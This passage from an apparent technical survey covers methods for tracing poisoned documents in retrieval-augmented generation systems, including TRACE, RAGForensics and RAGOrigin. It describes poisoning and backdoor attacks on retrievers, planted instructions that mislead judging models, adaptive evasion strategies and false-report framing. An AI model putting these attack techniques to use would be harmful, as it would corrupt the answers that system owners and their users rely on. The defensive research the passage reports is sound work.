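Explaining one failure would take K gradients, not millions, because documents outside the top K did not contribute to the answer. The amount of computation is therefore a weaker objection to using these methods than the size of the database suggests. The investigator may have to look further down the ranking to find poison that could cause the next failure, but still would not have to search the whole database.

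Researchers can also soften top-K selection. Xie and colleagues rewrite it as a transport problem that splits the documents' fixed total mass between "selected" and "not selected". They add a term that smooths the solution, so each document gets a share between 0 and 1 and some part of the gradient is always nonzero. Less smoothing brings the result closer to true top-K selection. *CLaRa* (2025) describes a common compromise for training RAG systems, in which the system answers with true top-K selection but computes its gradients as if the selection were smooth.

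The formula in *CLaRa* can serve as an influence score for documents. Suppose the system draws one document at random, with a probability p(d) that rises with its similarity to the question. Let p(y|d) be the probability of the wrong answer when the model reads document d, and p(y) the average of this probability over the draw. A small increase in the document's score then lowers the loss on the wrong answer at the rate

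p(d) × [p(y|d) − p(y)] / p(y)

This is positive if the document makes the wrong answer more likely than average. In the example with three documents, a reasonable amount of smoothing gives a 57% chance of drawing the honest document at 0.82, a 38% chance of drawing the poison and a 5% chance of drawing the other honest document. If the model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time after reading the poison and 2% after reading either honest document, the poison scores +0.59 and the honest documents score −0.54 and −0.05. The softened gradient therefore identifies the poison, although the true gradient was zero.

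However, the softened system reads one document at a time, while the system that failed put two in the same prompt. The formula also uses only the probability of the wrong answer after each document, not a gradient through the language model. An investigator could measure this probability directly, and RAGOrigin, Zhang and colleagues' tracing system, does something similar.

Gradients are directly useful when the attacker has poisoned the retriever's training. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained retrievers to skip useful, unaltered documents when a question contains a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors as triggers. The retriever almost never returns the attacker's passages for questions without errors, but often returns them for questions with errors, even when those passages make up only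 0.048% of the collection.

Tracing such a backdoor requires an influence function for the contrastive loss, which many retrievers use in training. This loss pulls the embedding of a question towards that of its matching text and pushes it away from the other texts in the batch. The standard derivation changes the weight of only one example's own term in the loss, but in a contrastive loss each example also appears in the terms of every other example in its batch. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) separately derives an example's influence through its own term and through the other terms, for models that match images with text. The mathematics is therefore available, but an owner who downloaded the retriever may not have its training data.

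### Gradients on the words in the prompt

Once the retriever has chosen the documents, top-K selection no longer matters. What remains is a language model reading a prompt, and the model's output changes smoothly with the embedding of each token. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, use this in a method called TRACE. It requires an open language model but no training data. The influence of token i is

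influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | prompt)‖

The gradient is with respect to the token's embedding, and y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The norm measures how sensitive the model is to the token, but not whether the token makes the phrase more or less likely.

TRACE first finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that appear in several documents. It then checks each candidate by substituting it for y and computing the influences again. If the same influential tokens again appear in several documents, TRACE raises an alarm. The reasoning is that planted texts all push the same answer, so that answer should appear in several of them. The alarm applies to the whole retrieved set, but the owner can then look for the documents that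 contain the suspicious phrase.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG on six open models, with five retrieved documents per question. It detected more than 90% of the attacks on nearly all the models with loose thresholds, and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean questions overall with strict ones. An owner would have to choose one setting, and so would not get both results. A compromise setting detected 88% of attacks on three of the models, with false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The suspicious tokens included part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on two of the datasets and in at least 70% on the third.

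If one question in a thousand is under attack, the compromise setting would produce about 88 true alarms and 13,000 false ones per 100,000 questions. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen. A smaller share of the alarms is false when the owner runs TRACE after a failure, and only on questions that users have reported.

TRACE can also flag clean documents as manipulated when they agree. Chen and colleagues put together 17 sets of clean documents, each with at least three that supported the correct answer. Across three models, TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these cases. The test was small, but the problem follows from the method, which detects repeated answers and cannot determine whether they are true. It may also miss an attack that uses a single planted document, or several that word the same answer differently.

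### Deleting a document and asking again

Retrieval makes the counterfactual test much easier. An investigator who suspects a document can delete it and ask the question again, which takes seconds and doesn't change the model. With five retrieved documents, the investigator can test all 31 possible sets. Language models often choose words partly at random, so it is best to repeat each test or turn the randomness off.

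The investigator can also rule out almost every document in the database at once, because a document that the retriever did not select cannot have influenced the answer. If the system searches several times before answering, the investigator can rule out only the documents that none of the searches returned, because a document from an early search may have shaped the later ones.

Testing one document at a time can still fail because of the group effect, since deleting one of two planted texts leaves the other in the prompt. This probably explains why two tools, ContextCite and AttriBoT, did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tried them on nine attacks. Both tools estimate how the output would change if parts of the prompt were missing, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, lists ContextCite among the methods that trace a statement back to parts of the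 prompt. ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of the poison and flagged 24% to 36% of the harmless texts, and AttriBoT did worse. Zhang and colleagues blame the tools' reliance on a single measure, but single measures that scored each text by itself did much better in their own experiments.

Deleting poisoned texts can also bring more of them into the prompt. Suppose K = 2 and an attacker has planted three texts with similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, while the best clean documents have 0.70 and 0.65. The retriever selects the first two planted texts. If the investigator deletes both, the retriever selects the third along with the best clean document, and the answer may still be wrong. The prompt contains only clean documents once the third is deleted too. The investigator therefore has to keep searching until all K retrieved documents are clean.

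The database may change between the failure and the trace. An attacker who controls a web page can remove the planted text once it has worked, so the system's owner should keep a copy of the documents behind each answer. RAGCharacter, the system in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), keeps such a record by logging every step of an ordinary query. After an alarm, it ranks the passages in the logged documents by how likely they are to be the poison. This would help when someone has altered one sentence in a long, legitimate page, because the owner could remove that sentence and keep the rest.

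### RAGForensics asks a language model to judge each text

RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, builds the repeated search into its procedure. It starts with a reported question and the wrong answer:

1. The retriever returns the top K texts for the question.
2. A language model reads each text together with the question and the reported answer. It has to say whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true, and briefly explain its judgment.
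3. The system sets aside the texts that the model has labelled as poison and retrieves again from the rest of the database.
4. The search ends when the system has found K texts that the model considers harmless.

The language model that does the judging can be different from the model that failed. The investigator needs to query the judging model and the retriever, but doesn't need the parameters of either.

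The researchers tested RAGForensics on two versions of PoisonedRAG and on an attack that plants instructions to the language model. They used three question-answering datasets and 50 failures for each combination, with five planted texts per question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts. The table compares it with three of the six baselines on the simple version of PoisonedRAG. Each cell gives results for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

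| Method | Poison missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0% / 2.8% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 2.4% / 2.3% |
| Asking the model which texts it used | 19.4% / 22.5% / 33.3% | 0% / 2.6% / 0% |
| Matching keywords in the texts | 3.9% / 0% / 2.0% | 34.1% / 29.1% / 49.2% |
| Clustering the retrieved texts | 31.5% / 29.5% / 53.0% | 2.2% / 19.6% / 1.0% |

The clustering baseline is adapted from the system by Shan and colleagues. A language model sorts the retrieved texts into two groups, and the investigator checks which group produces the wrong answer. The baseline uses neither gradients nor unlearning, so its weak results are little evidence of how well the original system would perform.

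RAGForensics depends on the quality of its judging model. It did about equally well with three versions of GPT-4, but when Chen and colleagues reran it with open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, it detected between 85% and 99% of the attacks. TRACE detected between 95% and 100% and was faster, but that comparison used the loose thresholds for TRACE, which would also raise more false alarms.

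The researchers also tried two attacks that exploit knowledge of how RAGForensics works. In one, each planted text ends with a false statement that it will lead the model to the correct answer. In the other, each planted text contains both the correct answer and the wrong one. Against an undefended system, these attacks still succeeded between 40% and 98% of the time. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 4.3% of the harmless ones.

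### RAGOrigin scores the texts instead

The same group later found attacks that RAGForensics could not trace. Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison can make a RAG system refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang and colleagues tested these four attacks, along with five others that push a specific wrong answer. The table shows some results on Natural Questions, including the attack success rate after the investigator deleted the flagged texts.

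| Attack | RAGForensics: poison missed | RAGForensics: success afterwards | RAGOrigin: poison missed | RAGOrigin: success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (simple version) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIAR | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, instructions inside the planted texts also mislead the judging model. This is a basic weakness of using a language model to judge poisoned texts. The earlier tests did not reveal the problem, even though they included planted instructions and two evasion attempts.

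RAGOrigin, an alternative, first determines how many texts to examine. It sorts the database by similarity to the question, divides it into blocks of K texts, and gives the language model one block at a time to check whether the model repeats the wrong answer. The search stops as soon as half of the tested blocks do not produce the wrong answer. With five planted texts at the top and K = 5, the first block produces the wrong answer and the second does not, so the system examines 10 texts. If the first three blocks produced the wrong answer and the next three did not, it would examine 30.

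Each text u in this range then gets three scores. The last two use a separate open model, which Zhang and colleagues call the proxy:

- The embedding similarity is the retriever's own score for u and the question.
- The semantic correlation is the average log probability that the proxy gives to the words of the question after reading u.
- The generation score is the average log probability that the proxy gives to the words of the wrong answer after reading u and the question.

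RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then averages them. It then uses k-means to split the texts into two clusters and flags the cluster with the higher average as poison.

A planted text needs a high similarity score to get into the prompt and a high generation score to change the answer, so an attacker who lowers either score to avoid detection tends to weaken the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd found a similar conflict for attackers who try to hide poisoned training data from gradient-based methods.

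Across five datasets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts and missed less than 1% of the poisoned ones. If each trace covers five harmless texts, a 3% error rate means one wrongly flagged text in about every seven traces. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 graphics cards and cost less than a tenth of a cent in language model fees. Accuracy stayed at 98% or higher when Zhang and colleagues enlarged the database to 16.7 million texts.

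The choice of proxy model hardly mattered, and even one with half a billion parameters classified at least 97% of the texts correctly. A planted document works mainly through its content, and different language models probably respond to that content in similar ways. Substitute models were much less reliable for tracing training data, where the scores depend on the gradients of one particular network.

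The adaptive search range mattered more than the combination of scores. Each of the three scores alone classified between 89% and 100% of the texts correctly on Natural Questions. But when RAGOrigin looked only at the top K texts, it missed 48% of the poison from the simple version of PoisonedRAG and 80% from Phantom. Some poison may have ranked just below the cut-off. The clustering may also have caused misses, because k-means always splits the texts into two groups. If all five retrieved texts are poison, some of them end up in the group that RAGOrigin clears. Extending the range until half of the blocks are harmless gives RAGOrigin harmless texts to compare the poison with.

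### Attacks on RAGOrigin

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against simulated attackers who had complete knowledge of it. The attackers added a harmless text on the same subject to each planted one, added a planted text meant for another question, or searched for extra words that would lower the semantic correlation and the generation score. They did not try to lower the embedding similarity, because that would have kept their texts out of the prompt. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found nearly all of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless texts.

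In another test, the planted texts worked only in combination. One states that Tim Cook runs Apple in 2024, that Sam Altman will in 2026, and that the current year is 2024. Another tells the model to answer questions about Apple's chief executive only for 2026. The model still answers correctly when given only the first text, but answers wrongly when given both. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the poison across the five datasets, even though it computes its generation score for one text at a time, which should make such pairs hard to detect. The other two scores probably stayed high because each planted text began with the target question. A pair that reached the prompt without repeating the question would be a harder test.

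Neither system can trace attacks that aim to produce random errors, because tracing requires a particular wrong answer to look for, and a random error gives little evidence of which text caused it.

### When nobody planted anything

A user may report an answer that is wrong for reasons other than poisoning. RAGOrigin's clustering would still flag some documents, so the owner has to check for these ordinary errors separately. Zhang and colleagues ask the language model the same question without any documents and treat the failure as an ordinary error if the answer stays the same. This check identified 97% of the ordinary errors in their tests. With RAGForensics, the owner deletes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the wrong answer persists, poison was not the cause, and the owner can add a correct text to the database, written so that the retriever will select it.

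These checks don't separate malice from honest mistakes. An outdated article that names a company's former chief executive can cause a wrong answer, and the answer will change when the owner deletes the article. RAGForensics would probably flag the article, because the judging model has to ignore whether the text is true.

False reports are a more serious problem for RAG systems than for trained classifiers. An attacker would have to construct a special input to frame a supplier of training data, but might get an honest document deleted from a RAG system just by reporting a correct answer as wrong. The tracing system then looks for texts that support the answer, which are the honest ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is open to such attacks and recommend that a person verify the findings. That person should first check whether the reported answer is wrong.
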